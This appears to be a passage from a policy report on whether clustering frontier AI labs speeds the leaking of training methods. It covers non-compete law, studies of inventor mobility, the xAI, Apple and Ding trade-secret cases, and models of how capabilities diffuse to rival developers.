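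After a state tightened enforcement of non-competes by an average amount, its patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, fell by 16 to 18%. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years. High-quality patents fell at least as much as the rest.

Johnson and colleagues found that when non-compete enforcement became stricter, listed companies invested more in intangible assets, such as research, but produced far fewer patents. Inventors moved between companies less, and fewer people started new ones. In theory, stricter enforcement could have led to more patents instead, because a company has more reason to pay for research when it doesn't expect its researchers to leave with the results.

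Two further results suggest that job moves were spreading knowledge. Patenting fell most in the technologies where inventors' mobility fell most. Stricter enforcement also had twice as large an effect on patents that cited other American companies' work as on patents that didn't. That difference would have no obvious explanation if non-competes only made people less ambitious or start-ups harder to staff.

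Reinmuth and Rockall reached similar conclusions with a slightly different method. They scored each state's law on seven questions, such as how broad a restriction the courts will accept, and scaled the total from 0 to 1. In their main sample of 26 legal changes between 1991 and 2016, the average change was 0.09. An increase in enforceability of that size reduced patenting by 13% and inventors' moves between companies by 22%. They didn't weight patents by citations, because a change in mobility might also change whose work inventors cite.

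Reinmuth and Rockall also studied Ohio, where the state supreme court suddenly widened the circumstances in which employers could enforce non-competes in March 2004. They compared Ohio with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier patenting had followed a similar course. After the ruling, patenting and inventors' job moves within Ohio fell behind those in the comparison group. In the latest version of the research, *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (2023, revised 2025), they report a larger effect on the most novel patents and the most innovative companies.

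The new studies disagree about some effects of stricter non-compete enforcement. Johnson and colleagues found that it reduced the number of new businesses, while Reinmuth and Rockall found no clear effect. Jeffers found that it raised investment in physical assets and left intangible investment unchanged, the reverse of what Johnson and colleagues found. The evidence that patenting and mobility fall together is stronger than the evidence about companies' research budgets.

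The estimates of mobility are also hard to compare. Hawaii's outright ban changed technology workers' mobility by 11%, but a shift of less than a tenth of the legal scale changed inventors' mobility by 22%. Inventors are a much narrower group, and the methods differ. Neither figure is a good forecast of how mobility would change if California began to enforce non-competes against AI researchers.

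### Objections to this evidence

The legal scholars Barnett and Sichelman argued in 2020 that enforceable non-competes can help innovation, and that the studies available at the time couldn't support firm conclusions. Johnson and colleagues designed their own study partly to answer these arguments.

The comparison of Silicon Valley with Route 128 is the weakest part of the case against non-competes. California's ban had important exceptions while the Valley was growing. Engineers around Boston changed jobs and founded spin-offs in the 1970s and 1980s even though Massachusetts enforced non-competes. Boston's companies had specialised in minicomputers, and the arrival of the personal computer would have hurt them under any employment law. The area also recovered and became a leading centre for the life sciences.

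California's employers have other ways to keep people or restrain them after they leave. They can hold back part of an employee's pay for several years, or sue over trade secrets. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber in 2017 after the engineer Anthony Levandowski left and founded a start-up that Uber bought. The judge barred Levandowski from working on the disputed technology during the case, and Uber settled for $245 million. An employer needs evidence of wrongdoing to win such a case, but not to enforce a non-compete, which bars the move itself.

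The newer research answers the statistical objections better than it answers the historical ones. Earlier studies each used a few legal changes, whereas Johnson and colleagues used all of them. They also considered whether companies with tighter control of their staff were keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. Drug and medical-device companies patent nearly everything because competitors can take their products apart, yet their patenting fell too. Johnson and colleagues also detected no change in companies' reported use of valuable trade secrets.

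Johnson and colleagues also tested whether inventions had only moved to more permissive states. They compared technologies by how much of their research took place in states that later changed their laws. National patenting fell in the affected technologies, whereas it should have held up if inventions had merely moved. They estimate that an average tightening in every state would reduce citation-weighted patenting in a typical technology by 23%, compared with 18.4% within a state that acted alone.

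This evidence is fairly convincing about patents, but frontier labs patent few of their core methods. Reinmuth and Rockall point out that non-competes mainly protect what patents leave out, including research methods, unfinished work and knowledge of what failed. Job moves are therefore more relevant to AI labs, but patents are a less relevant measure of the knowledge that spreads through them.

### AI workers in ordinary companies

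In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun studied AI workers directly, identifying about 1.2 million of them by searching job titles and descriptions for AI terms. Of the 3,502 listed American companies in their sample, 2,189 hired at least one between 2010 and 2023. The recruits came from 15,964 companies.

Wang and colleagues scored each company by the average share of staff who worked on AI at its recruits' former employers. If a retailer hires three AI workers from a company where 4% of staff work on AI and one from a company where 0.4% do, its score is (3 × 4% + 1 × 0.4%) ÷ 4, or 3.1%. Wang and colleagues then tested whether companies with higher scores had higher sales from the same materials, capital and staff.

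Firms with higher scores had slightly higher sales. The estimate implies that doubling the score goes with sales about a third of one percent higher. Earlier research found an effect four to six times as large for ordinary IT workers. The headline result, that AI spillovers are two to three times those of ordinary IT, appears only after adjusting for the number of workers. AI workers made up about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with about 2% for IT workers. Dividing each effect by the corresponding share gives 2.5 for AI and between 1 and 1.5 for IT. So each AI recruit seems to bring more knowledge than each IT recruit, although AI recruits as a group brought less.

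Successful companies may simply be better at attracting people from AI-heavy employers. Wang and colleagues tried to account for this with non-compete law. Strict enforcement in a recruit's home state makes the recruit harder to hire, for reasons largely unrelated to the hiring company's quality. Estimates based on these legal differences pointed in the same direction, including when the researchers left out California-based companies. They were also much larger, and Wang and colleagues sensibly rely only on their direction.

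The gains came almost entirely from hiring people who had worked at companies with flat hierarchies and a habit of quick experiments, a description that seems to fit frontier labs. However, the study measures flatness by dividing a company's staff by its number of management levels, and the number of levels can't exceed 12. A company with 10,000 employees and ten levels scores 1,000, while one with 100 employees and five levels scores 20. The gains may therefore partly reflect the benefit of hiring from large companies.

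Frontier labs already know much of what most of these employers still have to learn. A retailer that hires its first machine-learning engineer from Google may learn how to build a working system. A frontier lab that hires from another already knows how, so it gains only what is particular to the other lab. That might add little to what it knows, but it could be worth far more than a third of one percent of sales if it includes an important algorithmic secret. The average across thousands of companies doesn't show how much a frontier lab gains from such a hire. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed companies during the study, so they could appear in the data only as former employers, and most of the 1.2 million workers had probably never helped train a frontier model.

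### Where employers can enforce non-competes now

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a nationwide ban on almost all non-competes, which would have cancelled some thirty million existing contracts, according to Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*. A federal court in Texas set the ban aside that August, before it took effect. In September 2025 the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, voted 3–1 to drop its appeals and accept the ruling. It formally removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026 (FTC, 2026).

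For now, states decide how to regulate non-competes. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress reintroduced a bill in September 2026 that would limit them nationally, according to Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026).

California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma have near-total bans on non-competes. Washington, the home of Microsoft and Amazon, will join them on 30 June 2027, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). The new law cancels existing agreements as well as future ones. It also covers clauses that make people forfeit money if they join a competitor, which employers could otherwise use in place of non-competes. Until then, Washington bans non-competes only for workers who earn less than a set amount, so well-paid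 AI researchers can still be bound by them, according to Fennemore's *Washington’s Noncompete Law Is Changing Again* (2026).

In Britain, an employer can enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and geographical area, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*. About five million employees have a non-compete, which typically lasts around six months, according to Macfarlanes' *Shorter, smarter or scrapped*.

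The British government wants to reform non-compete law to help knowledge spread. In a working paper of November 2025, it complained that non-competes were "limiting knowledge spillovers", the Law Gazette reported. Its options included a complete ban, as in California, and a ban only for people earning below a set salary. Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025) gives £125,140 as one suggested threshold. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, favoured a ban below a threshold and a limit on the length of non-competes above it.

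AI companies have been part of the campaign. In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind staff, published an open letter from 20 founders against non-competes and long notice periods, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation, saying that some companies had gone "too far" (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). The announcement included no details of how the law would work (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*), and the Budget later that month added little detail (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*).

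| Place | Can an employer enforce a non-compete against a highly paid researcher? | Change under way |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | None needed for free movement |
| Washington | Yes, within limits | Near-total ban from 30 June 2027 |
| New York | Yes, if a court finds it reasonable | A federal bill could limit it |
| Britain | Yes, if a court finds it reasonable | The government has promised a law but not its terms |

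The effect on AI labs in London will depend heavily on who the ban covers. A ban only for people earning below £125,140 would probably leave most senior frontier researchers bound by non-competes, while a complete ban would free them. Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that employers could also respond with gardening leave, which keeps a departing employee on the payroll but away from the office, and unable to start the new job until the notice period ends. The government says it will look at long notice periods too.

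OECD researchers, as summarised by Conversable Economist, found that non-competes reduce job moves and knowledge spillovers even where courts won't enforce them. Employees may not know that the clause is unenforceable, or may not want to pay a lawyer to find out. Researchers at frontier labs can get legal advice more easily than most employees, so such clauses probably deter them less.

### Telling the effect of place from the effect of law

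Knowledge could spread at different rates in two equally dense clusters if their employment laws differ. A researcher in San Francisco can resign from one lab and join another almost at once. The same researcher in London might have to wait six months, by which time some of what they know would be out of date.

A fair test of clustering therefore has to hold the law constant. A new campus in San Francisco would bring labs closer together without changing anyone's right to leave. If labs dispersed from California to states that enforce non-competes, distance and law would change together, and observers might wrongly credit distance for any fall in leaks. Even at a single guarded site, fences and searches don't stop a researcher from resigning and taking a job elsewhere.

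The earlier example of an unreleased method can show how the two effects differ. It assumed that talk and hiring together cause one leak every two years on average. Suppose each accounts for half of that risk. These figures are illustrative, except for the 22%, which is Reinmuth and Rockall's estimate for an average legal change.

| What changes | Average life of the secret |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months |
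| Law: 22% fewer job moves | 27 months |
| Law: as many moves, but each one six months later | 27 months |
| Place: half as much talk, with hiring unchanged | 32 months |
| Both: half as much talk and 22% fewer moves | 38 months |

A change from California's ban on non-competes to ordinary enforcement would be much bigger than the average change in Reinmuth and Rockall's data, so the legal effect could be larger than the table suggests. But even a law that stopped every leak through hiring would not stop leaks through conversation. In the earlier example, 22% fewer job moves would keep a method already in a released product secret for only about five more days on average.

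Johnson and colleagues cite a finding by Belenzon and Schankerman that knowledge from university patents spread over a wider area in states with weaker non-competes. Free movement of workers may therefore help ideas leave a cluster as well as circulate inside it. Moving labs apart would achieve less if their researchers could still switch between them freely and were willing to relocate.

These studies also complicate the finding by Jin and colleagues that having more inventors in a city doesn't make each one more productive. If letting workers change jobs more freely raises a state's patenting, a cluster with open hiring may speed up research even if its size alone doesn't. California's law could then be helping the frontier labs advance faster, as well as learn from each other.

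Economists count both effects as benefits. Johnson and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Dasaratha that companies choose too much secrecy because they ignore what other companies would gain from their ideas. When an idea helps to build a dangerous capability, its spread also harms the public. A company that ignores this harm may choose too little secrecy, which would weaken or even reverse the usual case for letting workers move freely between companies.

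Strict non-competes are still not an obvious safety measure, because they would slow the spread of safety methods along with other knowledge and make it harder for a worried researcher to leave a careless lab for a more careful one. They might also have prevented former OpenAI employees from founding Anthropic. People who think the world has too many frontier labs could see that as a benefit, but it would be a drawback to those who think Anthropic has made the other labs more careful.

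## How people and knowledge move between AI labs today

Knowledge should spread quickly between frontier AI labs in the San Francisco Bay Area, because several are within an hour's drive of each other and California law lets their staff join a competitor almost immediately. If clustering causes technical advances to leak, the evidence should be easiest to find there. So far, the public record contains many staff moves and a few lawsuits, but very little proof that a particular person took a particular method to another lab.

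### Who has moved where

Fletcher and Khan mapped the careers of about 60 leading people across some 40 organisations. More of their moves started or ended at OpenAI than at any other organisation. OpenAI's early talent came largely from Google Brain, where Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked before joining. Amodei and Olah later left to help found Anthropic.

The clearest examples of know-how moving between labs are in post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. John Schulman, who did much to develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024. Six months later he became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up several of whose founders had led the post-training of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In January 2026 three of the start-up's founders returned to OpenAI together.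 Another engineer, Kyle Kosic, left OpenAI in May 2023 to help found xAI and returned a year later.

People who leave one AI lab for another and later return can take the first lab's methods to the second, then bring back knowledge of what the second was planning and what had gone wrong there.

Some of the knowledge that people took from one lab to another was never secret. Jared Kaplan worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data, and this work later became the basis of Anthropic's strategy. OpenAI had published the work, so any company could have read it, but Anthropic had the people who wrote the paper and were willing to risk a company on it.

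The founders of Anthropic had spent between two and four years at OpenAI, and those of Thinking Machines Lab an average of three to four. These figures cover only people who left, so they can't be used to calculate a retention rate. Fletcher and Khan chose their 60 people for their importance, and some links on their map are investments or research collaborations. The map is good evidence that the top of the industry is a small circle, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary researchers change labs.

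*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, published in October 2026, uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. Among companies that hired AI workers from other companies, the top tenth received 56% of these recruits in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Companies with more past AI hires also attracted more new ones, at a rate slightly more than proportional. In the United States, the estimates imply that a company with twice the accumulated AI hires of another would attract about 2.06 times as many new ones (2^1.046). The equivalent figure for other workers was 1.95.

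This means that knowledge from many employers increasingly flows into a few. But about 27% of the American companies at the core of the AI network dropped out of that core in a typical year, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other workers. The study's "retention" figures measure the share of companies that stay in the core, not the share of employees who stay at a company.

The data stop in 2022, before the hiring race that followed ChatGPT. They also assign each company to the region where its parent has its headquarters, so a researcher who left Google DeepMind in London for a rival American company would count as moving within the United States, whether the new job was in London or San Francisco. Nobody appears to have published the share of moves between frontier labs that stay within one metropolitan area. That share is probably high, since OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Thinking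 Machines Lab all have offices around San Francisco Bay. The same pattern may hold in Europe, where the three founders of the French developer Mistral came from the European research units of Google DeepMind and Meta.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. xAI sued OpenAI that September, alleging that OpenAI had poached them to get confidential information, including the source code of xAI's chatbot Grok.

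The case came to centre on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by a lawyer at the Boston firm Beck Reed Riden, recounts the dispute. OpenAI offered Li a job on 28 July 2025, and he accepted within days. xAI alleged that he had uploaded its entire code base to a personal cloud account. It sued Li separately and won a temporary order that kept him out of OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. OpenAI then withdrew the offer, so Li never worked there. He denies wrongdoing. xAI also accused a second engineer of copying source code to a personal device before moving to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the engineer had deleted the code before starting.

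Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI had done. Several of them had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter through the encrypted app Signal and had downloaded files while negotiating. Lin didn't think this was enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged a theft.

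xAI's second attempt focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, and wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case again, this time with prejudice, which means that xAI can't file it a third time. As Stempel reports in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. If that were enough to infer that OpenAI had sought secrets, any employer who asked such a question could face a lawsuit.

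In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and a few hours later OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, according to *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What the dismissal leaves open

Judge Lin never decided whether any of xAI's methods reached OpenAI. At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the conduct they describe would break the law. The case ended before xAI could demand OpenAI's internal records, and no court examined OpenAI's code.

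According to Stanciuc, Lin found that the complaint described at most the passive receipt of information, which federal trade secret law doesn't treat as misappropriation. A company can therefore learn something useful from a candidate without breaking the law, but such leaks still matter when assessing whether clustering labs would speed the spread of dangerous capabilities.

If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that something it lost had shaped one of OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden compares this with an earlier case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive of founding a competitor with stolen code. WeRide couldn't see the competitor's software, but its expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities the competitor showed ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. The competitor had also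 mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, as it would have to if it used WeRide's code. The judge found this persuasive enough to grant an injunction.

Methods could pass between AI labs regularly without leaving the kind of evidence that WeRide found. A frontier model has no visible hardware, such as a radar on a car's roof, that could reveal a copied method. Labs release models with new abilities every few months, so a sudden improvement isn't suspicious, and even a model's developers can't fully explain where a given ability came from.

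None of this shows that xAI's allegations are true. xAI tried twice to describe something that OpenAI had received and used, and the judge found both attempts inadequate. The dismissal shouldn't much raise or lower estimates of how much leaks between labs. We might learn more from a criminal case. In February 2026 the FBI was trying to prove that Li had stolen trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*. Even a conviction would leave open whether OpenAI used the secrets.

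The case also suggests that knowledge can spread through job interviews, which studies of job moves miss. Labs interview many more people than they hire, and a candidate may describe recent work to three labs but join only one, or none. Li's talk to OpenAI would not appear in any career database because he never started the job. Interviews also depend less on location than most conversations do, since labs can hold them by video.

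### What people may take with them

Trade secret law protects particular information. It doesn't stop employees from using the general knowledge, skill and experience they gain at work, because otherwise few people could change jobs within their own field. Engineers who change jobs risk a lawsuit if they take a file of training settings, but usually not if they only have a good sense of which settings to try first.

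The boundary between the two is unclear, and California draws it in the employee's favour. Courts in many other places accept a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, under which an employer can argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they are bound to use the employer's secrets. California's courts reject the doctrine because it would in effect create a non-compete. They have also held that possessing a trade secret without using it isn't misappropriation.

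A researcher who changes labs and warns new colleagues that a method failed at the old one may be revealing a trade secret, but the former employer will almost certainly never find out. Lawsuits can deter people from taking files, but they are much less effective at stopping people from sharing what they remember. The Linwei Ding case and Apple's suit against OpenAI are mostly about files and devices, partly because these leave evidence.

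### The Apple and Ding cases

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. The suit is about consumer devices, a field new to OpenAI, rather than AI models. In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

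This case has opened up much more of OpenAI's records than xAI's did. In October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to let experts copy the contents of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. That agreement doesn't establish that OpenAI had used the secrets before. Late that month the judge ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its staff's devices and its recruitment, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). The case had not yet come to trial.

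OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return. It alleges that a former employee took files about an unreleased AI product and gave the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Their dispute may eventually provide the best public account of what moves between a frontier lab and a large neighbour. That account will mostly cover hardware, though, and a device's design is easier to compare with a rival's than a training method is.

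Ding's prosecution, by contrast, ended in a conviction. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Some of the files were chip designs meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft. The judge threw out the espionage counts but not the theft counts, and on 1 September 2026 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, Miller reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

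There is no public proof that anyone built anything with these files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government, and the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Counting convictions or successful lawsuits would therefore be a poor way to measure leaks, because the courts upheld a conviction for a theft that may have spread no knowledge and dismissed a case in which some knowledge may have spread legally.

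A more recent prosecution did involve physical presence. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Planting such a device requires access to the building, which employees of a nearby lab don't normally have but might have on a shared campus.

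### Paid waiting in London

Google can enforce non-competes against researchers in London but not in California. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British AI staff to non-competes. These lasted six months for some researchers working on its Gemini models and up to a year for some senior researchers, and Google kept paying them during that time. Google said it used such terms selectively.

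Shared methods in AI improve about 3.5-fold a year, so if a researcher leaves DeepMind and waits a year before joining another lab, much of what was special about DeepMind's methods when they left will have become ordinary. A researcher who waits only six months will still know things that are useful to the new lab.

The wait protects Google less than its length suggests, because it does AI research on both sides of the Atlantic. If staff in both London and Mountain View know a method, a colleague in California can take it to a competitor while the Londoner is still on paid leave. The terms work best for secrets that only the London staff know. They also delay only the new job, so someone with a year off can meet friends at other labs in the meantime, although the duty of confidentiality still applies.

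If anyone could measure how long AI labs' secrets last in London and California, comparing the two would mostly show the effect of employment law. It would show less about clustering, because both places have clusters of labs. The British government's promised legal reform could remove much of the legal difference without any office moving.

### When AI does more of the research

Most of the evidence on tacit knowledge comes from a time when people did the work themselves, but AI is quickly taking on more of it. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that its engineers increasingly direct and review the work.

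Handing engineering work to AI agents could make hiring a weaker route for leaks. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a training system may remember only that it was fixed, whereas someone who spends months fixing it by hand remembers how it works. The details are in the code, the agent's logs and the written instructions that later agents read. If a lab trains its models on its own research records, some know-how may also end up in the model weights. A rival that hires the engineer would then gain less know-how than before, so moving the labs apart would do less to prevent leaks.

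The know-how would also be easier to steal in bulk, because anyone with the right access can copy an archive of failed experiments but not an experienced engineer's memory of them. Such leaks would resemble Ding's copying rather than gossip, and they wouldn't depend on where people live.

But AI could also make conversation more dangerous. A hint from a rival has always been less useful than it seemed, because the listener still had to make the idea work. If AI agents can do most of that work in weeks, an overheard sentence would be much more useful. The following example, with invented numbers, adds the time until a rival hears of an idea to the time the rival needs to make it work.

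| Situation | Months to hear of it | Months to make it work | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 4 | 8 | 12 months |
| The same, with labs closer together | 2 | 8 | 10 months |
| AI agents do most of it | 4 | 1 | 5 months |
| The same, with labs closer together | 2 | 1 | 3 months |

Moving closer shortens the leader's lead by two months in both cases. That is a sixth of the lead when people do the work and two fifths when AI agents do it.

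This argument has a limit, because agents that can quickly make a borrowed idea work may also be able to find it without help. In that case the secret won't last long, however far apart the labs are. Which effect is larger depends on how much compute a lab has for testing ideas. A lab that can't spare the compute for its agents to test a thousand ideas would gain a lot from hearing which one worked.

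Anthropic's figure can't settle this, because writing code is only part of research. People may write almost none of the code and still make most of the decisions about what is worth building, and a researcher can explain those decisions over dinner. For now, detailed know-how seems likely to be moving into records, while the ideas that are easiest to pass on stay in people's heads. That would make job moves a less important route for knowledge to travel between labs, and make conversation and theft more important.

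### The missing comparison

There is no similar group of labs spread over several regions, with the same laws and similar pay and computing power, that researchers could use to find out how much of the movement between labs around San Francisco is due to location. China's developers work in several cities, but they are under different employment law, have fewer advanced chips and are more likely to release their models. London's labs are largely branches of the American ones or, in DeepMind's case, part of Google, and Mistral is a single company.

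Researchers also cannot compare the Bay Area's labs with the same labs from a time when they were far apart, because Google Brain and OpenAI were neighbours from the day OpenAI opened.

The leading researchers might have moved just as often without the cluster. They are well known and well paid, and a lab in Denver could offer one of them enough to cover a house as well as the move. The less famous majority are harder to predict. People with a partner's job and children's schools to consider may switch labs readily within a city but refuse to leave it, and if so, most of the effect of dispersal would come from them. Neither talent study can test this, since one covers only leaders and the other doesn't record where people live.

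Better evidence may arrive soon, though mostly about how non-compete law affects job changes. When Washington's ban on non-competes takes effect in June 2027, researchers will be able to compare how often AI staff around Seattle change employers before and after, while the offices stay in place. The most informative evidence about distance would come from a frontier lab moving its research staff out of the Bay Area while its rivals stayed. So far the labs have opened branches elsewhere but kept their headquarters in California.

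## Who gains from a leak and whether it makes them dangerous

The danger of a leaked training method depends on whether the recipient can build a model with it and what safeguards the recipient uses, such as testing the model, limiting who can use it and training it to refuse harmful requests. Clustering mainly affects leaks to neighbouring labs and to the many start-ups in the same city. A hostile state or a criminal group would usually have to get the method from one of these labs or start-ups.

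### Four recipients

A neighbouring frontier lab could use a leaked method sooner than anyone else because it already trains similar models. It would probably also test the resulting model for dangerous abilities and try to block misuse. But criminals can rent a commercial model instead of building their own. Once two labs sell models with the same dangerous ability, an attacker only needs one of them to have weak safeguards.

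A small developer may have too little compute to gain much from a leaked method. But if it does succeed and publishes the model's weights, it can't take them back. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that the developer also gives up any control over how people use the model. Users can even retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals.

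A rival state's lab may have plenty of good researchers. More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). Chips are scarcer there, and a more efficient method partly makes up for the shortage. A rival state's lab might protect its model from thieves and refuse dangerous requests from the public, yet still give the military an unrestricted version. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI fit two of these descriptions, since they are Chinese developers that publish their weights.

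A criminal group would gain far more from stolen weights or an open-weight model than from a method for training a frontier model. Methods for small specialised models are a possible exception. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a model from the same year, and that similar biological tools could help people design weapons. Many more people could use a leaked method for a model of that size than one for a frontier model.

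### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Pilz and colleagues explain how a capability that only the richest developers have today becomes available to others. Money buys calculation, and calculation buys performance. They write this as

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h depends on the price of chips and f_a on the quality of the methods. Both improve over time. For example, training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

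Pilz and colleagues call this fall in the price of a given level of performance the *access effect*, because it lets more people reach that level. Through the *performance effect*, anyone who still spends $1,000 gets a better model than before. The biggest spenders therefore reach each new capability first, and they have usually moved further ahead by the time others reach it. A lab that keeps its method secret gets the performance effect, but others don't get the access effect until the method leaks or someone else invents it.

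The table gives an example with invented gaps. Suppose the leader has just reached a dangerous capability, and every developer keeps its spending constant. Effective compute per dollar grows about fivefold a year, which is roughly what the Mertens estimate of shared progress implies if chip performance per dollar also doubles every two years. A developer that is short of effective compute by a factor of S then waits ln S ÷ ln 5 years.

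| Developer | Shortfall in effective compute | Wait without a leak | Wait after learning a method worth a factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring frontier lab | 2 times | 5 months | None |
| Rival state's lab | 10 times | 17 months | 9 months |
| Small open-weight developer | 100 times | 34 months | 26 months |
| Criminal group | 1,000,000 times | 8.6 years | 7.9 years |

The leak saves each recipient about eight months, except the neighbour, which was only five months behind. The criminals would do best to wait for the open-weight developer to publish its model. With the leak, they would have the capability after 26 months instead of 34, without training anything. By then the leader's effective compute would have grown about 33-fold.

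Real developers don't keep their spending constant. The leaders have tended to raise theirs fastest, which widens the gap, though followers narrow it by training on the leaders' outputs. Barry estimates that open models are about half a year behind in cyberattack and defence, which suggests that the real wait can be far shorter than in the example. A leak would then save followers less time, but it would shorten a wait that was already brief.

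Pilz and colleagues describe the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people as a critical period for preparing defences. The leading developer can use its stronger model to find and fix security holes before weaker models can exploit them. But it first has to notice the capability, which developers sometimes do only after releasing a model, and the fixes don't help until someone installs them.

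Defence is harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly weaker one. In that case, keeping materials from attackers may help more, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A stronger model also helps less once performance on a task is so good that improving it makes no practical difference, although the leader could still run more copies of its model than anyone else.

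### When low-budget developers catch up

At MIT, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, asked whether a developer on a fixed budget ever catches up with one that keeps multiplying its spending. Both benefit from cheaper chips and shared methods. The poorer developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year, and the richer one's by a larger factor, b. If P(C) is the performance that effective compute C gives, and both start from C₀, the gap after t years is

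P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

They call a measure of performance "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers' scores eventually level off. Measures without a limit are meek only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, assuming their growth is reasonably regular. That is extremely slow, so most measures without a limit are mighty.

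The same two models can therefore look close together or far apart, depending on the measure. Suppose the poorer developer's model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the richer developer's on 0.1%, and any mistake ruins the task. The weaker model completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time, and the stronger one about 99%. But the weaker model has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while the stronger one has the same chance at about 693.

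Fogelson and colleagues apply this to dangerous capabilities. Some harms may depend mostly on whether a model reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. A model far above that level adds little danger, so low-budget developers may eventually become as dangerous as the leader. Other abilities have no obvious limit, including how many targets a model can attack and how well it adapts to active defenders. With these abilities, a leader that uses its model for defence has a better chance of staying ahead.

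Similar caution applies to comparisons between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads don't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That is worrying for harms that become possible once models reach a fixed level of capability, but it doesn't rule out a large American lead in the length or difficulty of the tasks that models can complete.

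For capabilities with a fixed threshold, keeping methods secret only delays poorer developers. Fogelson and colleagues assume that better methods reach everyone, and accept that secrecy could slow these developers a great deal. But as long as some progress is shared, they still catch up eventually. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips also delay a rival in these cases without stopping it. Their results concern the long run, and they expect the gap to widen before it narrows. A delay of a year could still be very valuable if defenders used it well.

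### Whether scattered labs create more rivals

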